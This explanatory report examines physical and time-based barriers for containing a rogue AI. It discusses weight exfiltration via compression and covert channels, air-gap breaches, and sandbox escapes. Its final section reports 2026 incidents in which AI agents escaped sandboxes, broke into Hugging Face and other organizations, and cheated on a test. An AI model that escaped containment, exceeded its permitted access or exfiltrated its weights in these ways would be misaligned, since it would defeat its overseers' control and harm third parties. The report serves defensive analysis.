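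In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner was making false claims.

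The effects also faded. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. But fading offers little protection when a decision is irreversible, because the key-holder only has to stay persuaded until they sign.

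None of this measures how well a trained custodian would resist. The participants were paid online volunteers talking to strangers, and nothing important depended on their answers. They had no instruction to refuse, no checklist and no reason to suspect an attack. Shifting someone's opinion on a policy question by a few points is very different from getting a guard to break a rule and risk being fired. But a rogue AI might have months to work on someone and many custodians to choose from, and it could threaten or bribe them as well as argue.

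The experiments suggest some precautions. A custodian could accept only short requests in a fixed format and wait before answering. This might remove the AI's advantage over a skilled human but not its ability to persuade, since the slowed-down AI was still about as effective as the coached debaters. Requiring several signatures also helps, but, as with AI monitors, it helps less if the officials read the same message and share assumptions.

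### The pressure to loosen constraints

Even a barrier that works may not stay in place. Constraints usually make an AI less useful, so competing owners have a reason to relax them. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every action its AI takes. If the AI proposes 1,000 actions a day and each takes a minute to review, the reviews take almost 17 hours a day. The company will be tempted to let routine actions through without review, and then to count more actions as routine.

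Hatfield-Dodds makes a version of this argument against plans to use verified software instead of generally capable AI. He doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so he expects some demand for the riskier systems to remain. He also thinks restricting AI to a tool that only answers questions is unstable, because someone will ask it for the best action, written as commands for a robot, and put the request in a loop. This turns the tool into an agent without any change by its developer.

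One answer is Tegmark's proposal to outlaw artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as governments ban the sale of drugs that lack them. Where authorities enforced such a law, developers would no longer gain by omitting the bounds, but a company or country outside the law's reach would still gain from looser rules.

The defenses also differ greatly in how much they burden their owners. Most of the work of a proof is done once. Engineers verified a circuit for dividing numbers in seven and a half hours of computing time, and the result holds for every chip that follows the design. Sometimes a constraint even improves performance, as it did in the route-planning experiment by Wang's group. Isolation and human approval, by contrast, slow their owners down and lose them business every day.

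Replacing equipment that already works is expensive too. Omohundro told Dickson's readers that society is unlikely to replace its insecure power-grid controllers and phone systems until a major event forces it to. Hatfield-Dodds predicts that owners will relax constraints, but he supports this with reasoning rather than data on how often they do. His prediction is most plausible for barriers that are a visible daily burden and prevent a disaster that has never happened, and much less plausible for a relief valve, which costs little and does not get in anyone's way.

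## The view that they carry a limited but dependable share

Many security engineers expect a determined attacker to get past any single barrier eventually, but they still build barriers because these can help in two ways. A barrier can rule out a whole class of attack, as encrypting a cable stops anyone who merely taps it from reading the messages. Or it can make an attack slower and harder, which gives someone time to notice and intervene. Christodorescu and colleagues write that in computer security, strengthening one component is rarely enough, so engineers put predictable checks at several levels, from the hardware to the network, to make attacks more difficult.

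On this view, non-learned defenses are useful if getting around them takes an AI long enough for the defenders to respond. They don't have to make catastrophe impossible, which is what Tegmark wants, and they can be useful even if the skeptics are right that a capable AI could get around each of them.

### Delay as a measure of security

Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, proposed judging defenses by the clock. Let P be the time a barrier resists an attack, D the time the defenders take to detect the attack, and R the time they take to respond. The barrier protects if

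P > D + R

Banks already buy vaults according to how long a given torch takes to burn through the wall. In a later article, Schwartau describes a jewelry store whose window can be broken at once with a hammer, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second and the police arrive two minutes later, so the owner has to consider how much robbers can carry off in 121 seconds. Schwartau recommends assuming that P is zero for computer networks too, because nobody knows how long a firewall will hold. Engineers can, however, say what ciphers and proofs resist and on what assumptions.

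Suppose a rogue AI needs 72 hours to break through the gateway that protects a water utility's pump controllers. Staff usually notice an intrusion after 24 hours and take another 12 to disconnect the controllers. The table shows how easily the result can change.

| Situation | P | D + R | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual conditions | 72 hours | 24 + 12 = 36 hours | Staff stop the attack with 36 hours to spare |
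| The attack starts at 6 p.m. on Friday, and nobody reads the alert until 9 a.m. on Monday | 72 hours | 63 + 12 = 75 hours | The AI controls the pumps for 3 hours |
| The AI works ten times faster | 7.2 hours | 24 + 12 = 36 hours | The AI controls the pumps for 28.8 hours |
| The gateway is twice as strong, but nobody is watching | 144 hours | No limit | The AI takes the pumps after six days and keeps them |

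With no detection behind it, a stronger barrier only postpones the loss.

The detector's position also matters. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on physical security, adds up the time an intruder needs to get through each barrier and move between them, but counts only the time from the first point of detection. If three barriers each take 24 hours to get through, the guards have 24 hours to respond when the only sensor is on the innermost barrier and 72 hours when it is on the outermost.

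Schwartau considers response the most neglected part of security. In February 2014, a hijacked airliner landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss fighter escort, because the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays. The pilot's intentions had been known for hours, so a faster alarm would not have helped.

A capable AI would shorten P. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, suggests that attackers could use AI to look for vulnerabilities during an operation instead of months in advance. Defenders can also use AI to shorten D and R, but their response may then depend on a model that shares the attacker's blind spots.

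A barrier can also be measured by how difficult and risky it is to get past, and for a rogue AI one of the main risks is discovery. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being noticed, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 is noticed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A barrier that requires many attempts therefore helps even if the AI eventually gets through. But if the monitor is bad at detecting that kind of attempt, it may miss all 20.

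### Where experts rank formal verification

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society which projects would most improve AI security. Fourteen people scored the projects' importance at a workshop. Formal verification ranked ninth out of 68. A national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI came first, followed by better sharing of incident reports and permission systems for AI agents. Two kinds of secure hardware came fourth and eighth.

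Formal verification did not make the top ten for cost-effectiveness, but this doesn't mean that the experts doubted it would work. The ranking divides a project's importance by its effort and by one plus the number of existing efforts, so projects that take little effort and that few people are working on rank higher. The top project, a public collection of security guidance, had an average importance of only 8.75 on a scale from −10 to 100.

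These rankings are weak evidence. The panel was small, and the scale converted a rating of 4 into 10 points and a rating of 5 into 100, so a single 5 counted as much as ten 4s. Several authors also work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, including the one on verification. They disclose this, and RAND, the research institute that employs some of the other authors, asked independent reviewers to check for bias.

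The reasons Gekker and colleagues give are more informative than the rank. They say that verification "cannot eliminate all risks" but can remove entire classes of vulnerability from the parts of a system that people can define formally. They suggest proving, for example, that:

- an AI agent cannot send more than a set amount of data to outside networks;
- computers in a data center can communicate only along approved routes;
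- an AI's rewritten version of a program behaves like the original;
- the logs of what happened are complete and unaltered.

All of these properties concern the machinery around an AI. Like the chip contracts described earlier, they do not establish whether what the AI sends over an approved route is harmless. Secure hardware is similarly limited, since it can keep a thief from copying a model directly but may not stop the thief from training an imitation on the model's answers.

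Of these projects, verified logs relate most closely to Schwartau's formula, because a rogue AI that could erase its traces would lengthen D. But someone still has to read the logs and recognize an attack.

### Defense without a central defender

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to make the whole world harder to attack, whereas security engineers usually protect one system for one owner. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help attackers, without giving more power to central authorities. The name stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants protection that doesn't depend on good people or good AIs being in charge.

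In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applies this idea to a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with engineered pathogens in 2030. He prefers protecting potential victims to hunting for attackers, partly because a powerful AI could take over a universal surveillance system and use it for its own attack.

Buterin's main example is airborne disease. His rough guesses are that better air filtering and ultraviolet light could cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid testing and quarantine by 3, and stronger immune defenses by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A disease that each infected person would otherwise pass to 15 others would then reach fewer than one on average, and outbreaks would die out. This result depends on detection and response, because without testing and quarantine the factor is only 6 and each person would still infect 2.5 others. Buterin says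 these measures would not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules).

He argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, since it would have a lot to lose. He doesn't claim that people would win such a conflict cleanly. Deterrence is plausible for an AI that can wait, but less so for one that expects its developers to shut it down next week.

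Buterin also expects software security to favor defenders in the long run, because developers could use the best bug-finding AI on their own code before releasing it. He makes exceptions for flaws that come from misunderstanding what people want and for software that isn't critical to security. His evidence for the trend is weak because it comes from an AI-generated survey of how many bugs programs contain. His reasoning is stronger, but it depends on defenders getting the bug finder as early as attackers do and on owners installing the repaired software promptly.

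In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025), who led work on the scenario Buterin criticized, objects to making protection the general rule. He points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. He would choose case by case between protecting potential victims and catching offenders.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that there may be too little time to build these defenses if superintelligence is only about six years away. He replies that the law could hold people liable for harm, including the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that proved insufficient, he would favor a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The signatures would apply to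 every chip at once, so nobody could use them to favor one company.

In Schwartau's terms, this response would need up to a week to take effect. It fits poorly with Buterin's preference for decentralization, because any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI.

### What has to be true for delay to help

Detection and response must keep working when the AI monitors fail. Gekker and colleagues warn against relying on one AI agent to approve another's actions, because the two probably share blind spots. They consider human review, hardware limits and formal verification more independent. But people who must approve many requests get tired and stop reading them carefully. One suggestion is to let an agent take reversible steps before review and undo them if the reviewer refuses. This gives the reviewer more time without delaying the work, but it doesn't help with irreversible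 actions.

Some detection needs no trained model. A broken seal shows that someone opened a cabinet, and a circuit breaker detects excessive current and cuts it off in one step. Such devices are dependable but narrow, since they respond only to what their designers specified.

Abram Demski, a participant in Kokotajlo's discussion, doubts that future defenses would be independent. In the scenario, AI systems would develop the new defensive technology, and the best of them would be allied. They could fail to produce anything that might stop a takeover, or produce poor versions of it. He adds that even hundreds of AI companies would all train their models with similar methods and data.

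Tom Davidson, another participant, replied that a company could ask human experts to list the most promising defenses and treat the AI's omission of an excellent idea as a sign of bad intentions. Kokotajlo answered that people rarely agree on which projects are obviously the best, so an AI could fund impressive but harmless ones without arousing enough suspicion. This problem is serious for defenses that nobody has invented yet, but smaller for seals, breakers and relief valves, which people already know how to make and test.

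These defenses also work only if the rogue AI is not too far ahead of the defenders. Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack. But he fears that defenders whose AI is six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI might find a strategy they had missed or sabotage their preparations. Buterin accepts that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

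A six-month lead matters more when progress is faster. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Buterin explained that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between a leader and its rivals, whereas faster-than-exponential growth widens it. If capability doubles every six months, a six-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its rivals. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes the leader 64 (2⁶) times as capable.

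Davidson thinks six months may not matter much, because building the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an AI would need to build anything. Defenders have time to catch up if it needs factories and robots, but they may not if it can succeed by using existing networks and persuading people who already hold power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that people seldom build defenses before a danger appears, even when they could. He asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before cases appeared. His objection is strongest against plans that require new equipment in every building. It is weaker against encryption and circuit breakers, which owners already buy to protect against ordinary criminals and accidents.

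Supporters of provable safety object for a different reason. If an AI can copy itself to an outside server in one minute, an alarm that brings an engineer in ten minutes is useless, and the engineer cannot take the copy back. A security engineer could accept this and still defend using delay elsewhere. The barrier itself has to hold where the harm would be fast and irreversible, which is a reason to use the limited supply of proofs and physical limits there. A weaker barrier with a good alarm may be enough where an attack takes days or its effects can be undone.

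## Whether physical limits bind a capable AI

Every AI runs on physical machines, so the laws of physics limit what it can do. But most of those limits lie far beyond what present equipment can reach, and a capable AI might improve the equipment or get people to replace it. The room for improvement varies:

- No signal travels faster than light, so a message to the far side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometers away, takes at least 67 milliseconds. That delay is too short to help a human defender.
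- Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Current AI chips use very roughly 10⁻¹² joules per arithmetic operation, hundreds of millions of times more, although each operation handles many bits. The minimum becomes an obstacle only for tasks that need astronomical numbers of operations, such as guessing a long cryptographic key.
- A communication channel can reliably carry at most B × log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second, where B is the range of frequencies it uses, S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. For a telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise, the maximum is about 30,000 bits per second. Broadband later carried more than a hundred times as much over the same copper wires by using a wider range of frequencies.

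Broadband is consistent with the formula because engineers changed B, the bandwidth, which depends on the equipment at each end of the wire. Most physical barriers that are useful against an AI likewise hold only while the AI cannot alter, replace or bypass some piece of equipment.

### Getting a model out through a slow link

To run outside its developer's control, a rogue AI would have to copy its weights, the numbers that training produces, to another computer. If the weights fill a one-terabyte file (8 × 10¹² bits) and the only link out of the data center is capped at one megabit (10⁶ bits) per second, the copy would take 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days.

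Such a cap limits theft no matter how the attacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network. But the 93-day figure depends on several assumptions that an attacker or the developer could change.

| What changes | Time to copy the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 93 days |
| The AI compresses the file to a sixteenth of its size | 5.8 days |
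| The AI compresses it to a hundredth | 22 hours |
| The developer raises the cap to serve 100 million users | 8 hours |
| The AI finds a second link that carries a gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| Someone walks out with the disk | Minutes |

The compression figures come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that thieves could shrink a model 16 to 100 times with little loss, although it measured performance only on small models. Compression also reduces the chance of getting caught. If defenders have a 1% chance of noticing the theft each day, the AI has a 39% chance of finishing a 93-day copy unnoticed, but a 94% chance if compression cuts the time to 5.8 days.

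Serving the developer's customers also requires a higher cap. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. At that rate, a one-megabit-per-second link could serve 360,000 people. A service with 100 million users would need about 280 megabits per second, enough to carry a terabyte in eight hours. If each user also received one image a day, the traffic would be about 50 times greater.

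Defenders can use compression too. Text shrinks more easily than model weights do, so a developer that compresses its model's replies can lower the cap without cutting off customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one. The weaker model would write the replies, and the stronger one would only answer the weaker model's questions, in a strictly limited number of bits.

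Defenders could also inspect outgoing traffic and let through only ordinary replies. A thief would then have to hide the weights inside replies to fake accounts. Brown and colleagues assume at most 200,000 such accounts, with a tenth of each text reply available for hidden data. At that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights would take about four and a half years, or about 100 days if they were compressed 16-fold. Inspection is a large improvement, but it relies on software that the AI might be able to compromise.

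The cap may also be software. If it is a setting on a router, anyone who controls the router can remove it. A transmitter whose circuits cannot send more than a megabit per second is a much better barrier, because no command will make it faster.

### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has limited outbound data in this way since 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary. The company hoped eventually to set them so low that even a thief who had compromised much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being detected. It also began requiring a second person's approval for access to weights. The same document lists phishing, stolen devices and coerced employees among the possible routes of attack, and a bandwidth limit would not stop a coerced employee from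 carrying the weights out on a disk.

In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic still listed the limits among its main controls and described its weights as "multi-terabyte," which would lengthen the copying time in proportion. It said its protections did not cover nation-states or sophisticated insiders. It defines these insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. A rogue model running on those systems would be in much the same position.

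The company has since moved toward closing the link. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. In May the company had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October 19, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had built prototypes to test how much air-gapped work would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had given less attention to the corresponding physical security, which would stop someone from taking the disk. These are the company's own accounts, and they give no figure for the cap, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

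### Safeguards with no software to attack

Industrial plants have used a more robust kind of physical limit for much longer than computers have existed. In a relief valve, a spring holds a disk closed against the pressure in a vessel. When the pressure pushes harder than the spring, the valve opens. Other devices work on similar principles:

- A rupture disk is a thin sheet that bursts at a set pressure.
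- A mechanical overspeed trip has a spring-loaded weight on a turbine's shaft. If the shaft turns 10% too fast, the outward force on the weight rises by 21%, and the weight moves out and strikes a lever that cuts off the steam.
- A hard-wired interlock is a switch in the power circuit itself. Opening a machine's guard door, for example, breaks the circuit and stops the motor.

None of these devices receives messages, so an AI that controls every computer in the plant still cannot send a command that holds a relief valve shut.

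The process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants, has a method for finding out where it lacks such devices. Plants already carry out process hazard analyses, or PHAs, in which a team lists the ways an accident could happen, with the causes, consequences and safeguards for each. A security PHA review, the subject of a book by Marszal and McGlone (2019), *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity*, goes through the same list with an attacker in mind. The International Society of Automation, ISA (2016), describes the steps:

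1. The analyst asks whether someone could trigger the cause by hacking. If not, the analyst moves on to the next scenario.
2. The analyst asks the same about each safeguard. If even one cannot be hacked, the analyst moves on.
3. If an attacker could trigger the cause and defeat every safeguard, the scenario counts as hackable. The severity of the consequences then determines how much computer security the plant needs.

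Suppose a hacked controller closes a vessel's outlet and the pressure rises. The safeguards are an alarm that prompts an operator to act, an automatic shutdown system and a relief valve. The method treats the alarm response and the shutdown system as hackable because both depend on computers. The relief valve is not hackable, so the scenario passes. Without the valve, the plant would need stronger computer security or an inherently safe device, which Marszal recommends as an alternative in *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack*.

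Parts of this approach have entered industry standards. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, an international standard for industrial safety systems, requires plants to assess the security of those systems (Cusimano and Gale, 2018, *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*). In a 2017 technical report, ISA directs assessors to look for hazards whose cause and barriers can all be hacked.

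A plant that passes the review can still be less safe from attack than from accidents. An attacker can disable the alarm and the shutdown system together, which leaves only the valve. The attacker might also cause a situation the valve was not designed for. For example, several vessels often vent into one shared pipe, which might be too small if an AI made them all vent at once.

### Designing for a successful break-in

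Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, promotes a broader approach called cyber-informed engineering. It asks engineers to consider what a sophisticated attacker could make a machine do, and to change the machine so that the damage is limited. Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, describe three types of physical control:

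- Direct replacement gives a job that software was doing to a physical mechanism.
- Redundancy adds a physical mechanism alongside the software, for example so that an action requires both to agree.
- A boundary mechanism lets software run the process within limits that a physical device enforces.

Engineers can also use stronger or simpler equipment. If a pipe can withstand the highest pressure its pump can produce, no command to the pump will burst the pipe. Some motor drives take their settings from a software tool, which an attacker could use to change them. Lampe and Gold suggest considering a drive with physical switches instead, or a plain motor starter if the process doesn't need variable speeds.

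The approach suits the problem of rogue AI because it does not depend on keeping the attacker out. A related method from Idaho National Laboratory starts by assuming that a capable adversary can get through the outer defenses, according to *Transforming Critical Infrastructure Security With Cyber Informed Engineering*, a white paper from the consultancy 1898 & Co. The approach's main weakness is that it is hard to scale. Lampe and Gold acknowledge that engineers often design these controls for one specific situation, so a solution for one plant may not fit the next. The laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* also presents the approach as a complement to ordinary cybersecurity, not a replacement for it.

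### Therac-25 and Triton

Two well-known cases show what can go wrong when safety depends on software, one without an attacker and one with.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing at least three. The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or fire a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that prevented the strong beam from firing unless the right parts were in place. The Therac-25 relied on software instead. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry, the software could register only part of the correction and fire the strong beam with no target in the way. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same programming error, which nobody knew about, but its interlocks stopped the beam and the error only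 blew fuses.

In 2017 attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and loaded malware, now known as Triton, onto its safety controllers, the computers that shut down equipment when conditions become dangerous. The controllers had a physical key switch to guard against reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. In August a check between the controllers' redundant processors failed, and the controllers shut down part of the plant. Investigators looking into the shutdown found the malware.

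The attackers caused no explosion, and their intentions are uncertain. But control of the safety system could have let them disable the automatic shutdown and then create the conditions it was meant to prevent. Anyone doing a security PHA review would have classed these controllers as hackable, however reliable they were, and looked for a mechanical safeguard behind them, of the kind the Therac-25 lacked.

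### What physics leaves open

Physical limits work best when a harm requires a large quantity of something, such as pressure, electric current or data, and all of it has to pass through one known place, but many harms don't meet both conditions. A link capped at one megabit per second can carry about 20,000 words in a second, enough for a detailed plan, a set of stolen passwords or thousands of payment instructions. The same link could send the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, which is about 30,000 letters or 60,000 bits, in 0.06 seconds. Whoever releases a virus also needs little energy or machinery, because the virus reproduces using the cells of the people it infects.

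An AI also doesn't need machinery of its own if people will do the physical work. Some might help for money or because they share its aims, and others might not know who they are working for. Marszal's slides class a person who opens a valve by hand as "not hackable yet." That classification is reasonable for malware, but less so for an AI that can call the person imitating a manager's voice.

An AI could defeat even a relief valve by deceiving a worker. Many relief valves have a hand-operated valve beneath them, which workers close to remove the relief valve for repair. If an AI forged a maintenance order and a worker closed the hand valve at the wrong time, the relief valve would be intact but the vessel would have no protection. Plants often lock these hand valves open for this reason, so the AI would also have to deceive whoever keeps the key.

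## Whether air gaps and network isolation hold

An air gap is one of the simplest physical limits, because it leaves no cable for data to travel along. But people also call a computer isolated when it is cabled to a network and software controls what passes through. The difference matters because the best-known containment failures of 2026, in which AI systems got out of tests and reached real companies, all involved software settings.

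### Grades of isolation

The table lists five common arrangements, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Grade | What separates the system | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sandbox | A program that restricts what other programs on the same computer may do | Any action the restrictions forbid | Anything that exploits a flaw or a wrong setting |
| Filtered network | Firewalls and relay services that pass only approved connections | Direct contact with unapproved addresses | Anything that an approved service will relay |
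| Data diode | An optical fiber with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other | All traffic in the reverse direction | Anything sent in the permitted direction |
| Full air gap | The absence of any network connection | All network traffic | Portable drives, people and faint physical signals |
| Shielded room | An air gap inside a metal enclosure | Most radio signals as well | Portable drives, people and some magnetic signals |

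Software enforces the sandbox and the network filter, so a programming flaw, a wrong setting or a stolen password can open them. The other three rely on hardware, and no command can add a transmitter to the receiving end of a data diode. Owners can also combine grades, for example by running a sandbox on an air-gapped computer.

The receiving side of a data diode cannot send anything back, so it cannot request missing data. The sender therefore transmits everything several times. If the link loses one data packet in 1,000 at random, sending each packet three times leaves about one in a billion missing.

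A diode's value depends on the direction in which it lets data pass. Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, a Czech report on a talk by the cybersecurity entrepreneur Erik Vaughan, notes that the US nuclear regulator requires a diode or an air gap between a reactor's safety systems and outside communications. A diode suits a reactor because the safety systems never need commands from outside. If it passes data only outward, engineers can monitor the plant and attackers can't send commands in.

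Containing an AI calls for an inward data diode, which lets data in but not out. Developers could send in data and questions, and the weights would stay inside, but nobody outside could read the answers. An outward diode would release the answers, along with anything else the AI sent. It would still make it harder for the AI to hack other computers, because breaking into a distant computer usually requires seeing how that computer responds. Installing one diode in each direction gives up most of the benefit, since software on the two sides can then exchange messages.

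### How attackers have crossed air gaps

The best-known breach of an air gap is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It reached the isolated controllers of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Stuxnet could spread on USB drives, and the security company Kaspersky later identified its first victims as five Iranian firms, some of which supplied industrial control equipment. Journalists have reported that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence helped get it into the plant.

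Later attackers used much the same routes. In *Jumping the Air Gap* (2021), the security company ESET reviewed 15 years of malware built to reach isolated networks. It found 17 such toolkits, all of which used USB drives to move data in or out, according to ESET researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2021). All 17 were designed for some form of espionage. Even Stuxnet collected information about engineering projects on the machines it infected, according to SecurityWeek. SecurityWeek also reports that the oldest sample of any of the toolkits dates from 2005. Researchers did not describe that toolkit publicly until 2014.

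ESET attributes more recent attacks on two organizations with air-gapped systems to a group called GoldenJackal. It says the group attacked a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019 and a European government organization repeatedly between May 2022 and March 2024. The embassy attackers used USB drives to get their programs onto the isolated computers. Their apparent aim was to steal confidential information, according to The Record's *State-backed ‘GoldenJackal’ hackers deploy new tools against government entities*.

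Attackers can also reach an air-gapped system through its suppliers. *Tick Group Weaponized Secure USB Drives to Target Air-Gapped Critical Systems*, from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes an espionage group that targeted one model of secure USB drive made by a South Korean defense company. The drive had features designed to meet South Korea's security guidelines, so a customer that followed the rules on approved equipment could still have been exposed. Unit 42 calls the technique uncommon.

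In all these cases the air gap stopped network traffic, but the attackers got across because people who needed to move files carried drives across it. This record covers only attacks that someone discovered, and it is less likely to include methods that left no drive to examine. Most of the known attackers were well-funded groups working for governments. An AI could perhaps write comparable malware, but it would still need to get someone to carry the drive, through deception, payment or the kind of persuasion discussed earlier.

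### Signals that leak from isolated machines

A working computer gives off radio waves, heat, sound and magnetic fields. Software can send a message by varying these emissions, and researchers call such a route a covert channel. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have demonstrated many covert channels in the laboratory. The table gives their results for three of them and the time each channel would take, at its best rate, to send a 256-bit cryptographic key or a one-terabyte model.

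| Experiment | Distance | Best rate | Key | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 40 centimeters | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 110 million years |
| 2018, from inside a metal shield | 1 to 1.5 meters | 40 bits per second | 6 seconds | 6,300 years |
| 2024 | 7 meters | 1,000 bits per second | 0.3 seconds | 250 years |

These channels are therefore fast enough to steal a key but far too slow to steal a large model. Even if the model were compressed to a hundredth of its size, the most extreme figure that Brown and colleagues considered, sending it would take two and a half years of uninterrupted transmission to a receiver in or near the room. But if a thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, stealing the 256-bit key that unlocks it is enough. A rogue AI could also use such a channel for coordination, since sending a 1,000-character instruction would take eight seconds at the fastest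 of these rates.

A covert channel works only if the attacker controls both a program on the isolated computer and a receiver within range. Planting the program is a large part of the difficulty for a spy, who must first cross the air gap some other way. A rogue AI already running on the isolated computer needs only the receiver, such as a compromised device that someone brings into the building. Keeping other electronics well away from the machine is therefore a cheap and useful precaution.

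Current models can devise such channels themselves. OpenAI asked agents on separate virtual machines (simulated computers that can share one physical processor) to exchange secrets without a network, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, which relays an October 2026 report in The Verge. The agents agreed on a code and passed the secrets through a side effect of the processor they shared. They were following instructions, and the secrets were dummies. The channel also depended on shared hardware, so putting the agents on separate computers would have removed it.

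### The containment failures of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes on cloud computers, without direct access to the internet. They could reach a shared service that downloaded software packages over its own internet connection. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used them to reach the internet through its connection.

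This was a sandbox inside a filtered network. Vaughan says in his talk that the isolation was a software setting on a shared cloud computer and that nobody had unplugged a cable. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that its controls "balanced security and utility" as it understood the threat at the time, because some of the work needed web pages or software packages. It concedes that withholding direct internet access is not enough when agents can exploit shared services that connect to the outside.

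The barrier delayed the agents only briefly. They first reached the internet through the package service on May 26. An internal team noticed some of this activity around then, and a security alert on June 27 led responders to the agents, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. In early July the agents' heavy use crashed the service, so OpenAI rebuilt it, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. Testing resumed on July 7. Agents had found another way out by July 8, and they broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19.

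In terms of Schwartau's formula, the repaired barrier held for about a day, and detection took another 11 days. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it improved them using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar attack. OpenAI also says the agents were trying to cheat on a test they could not otherwise pass, rather than to escape for its own sake. An AI trying to escape unnoticed would presumably have avoided crashing the service.

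Persistence seems to have mattered as much as skill. OpenAI wrote in July that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, while a newer model designed for long tasks often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. A network filter that was good enough for the earlier models could fail against the newer one with the same settings.

Other tests failed because of configuration errors. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity evaluations and gained unauthorized access to real organizations. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at the security company Forescout, distinguishes incidents in which models exploited flaws from those in which configuration errors had left a route open. In the misconfigured tests, some of which involved the security-testing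 company Irregular, the models had been told that they were in a simulation. A model told this may attack a real company without intending to break a rule. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had also identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries. It attributed them to test configurations and controls combined with the models' growing abilities.

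In September an OpenAI agent escaped again, reaching an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades that followed the July incident had proved insufficient. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* attributes the escape to a misconfiguration and dates it to September 2. Other reports give September 20, which fits better with the 11-day pause in training that ended on October 1.

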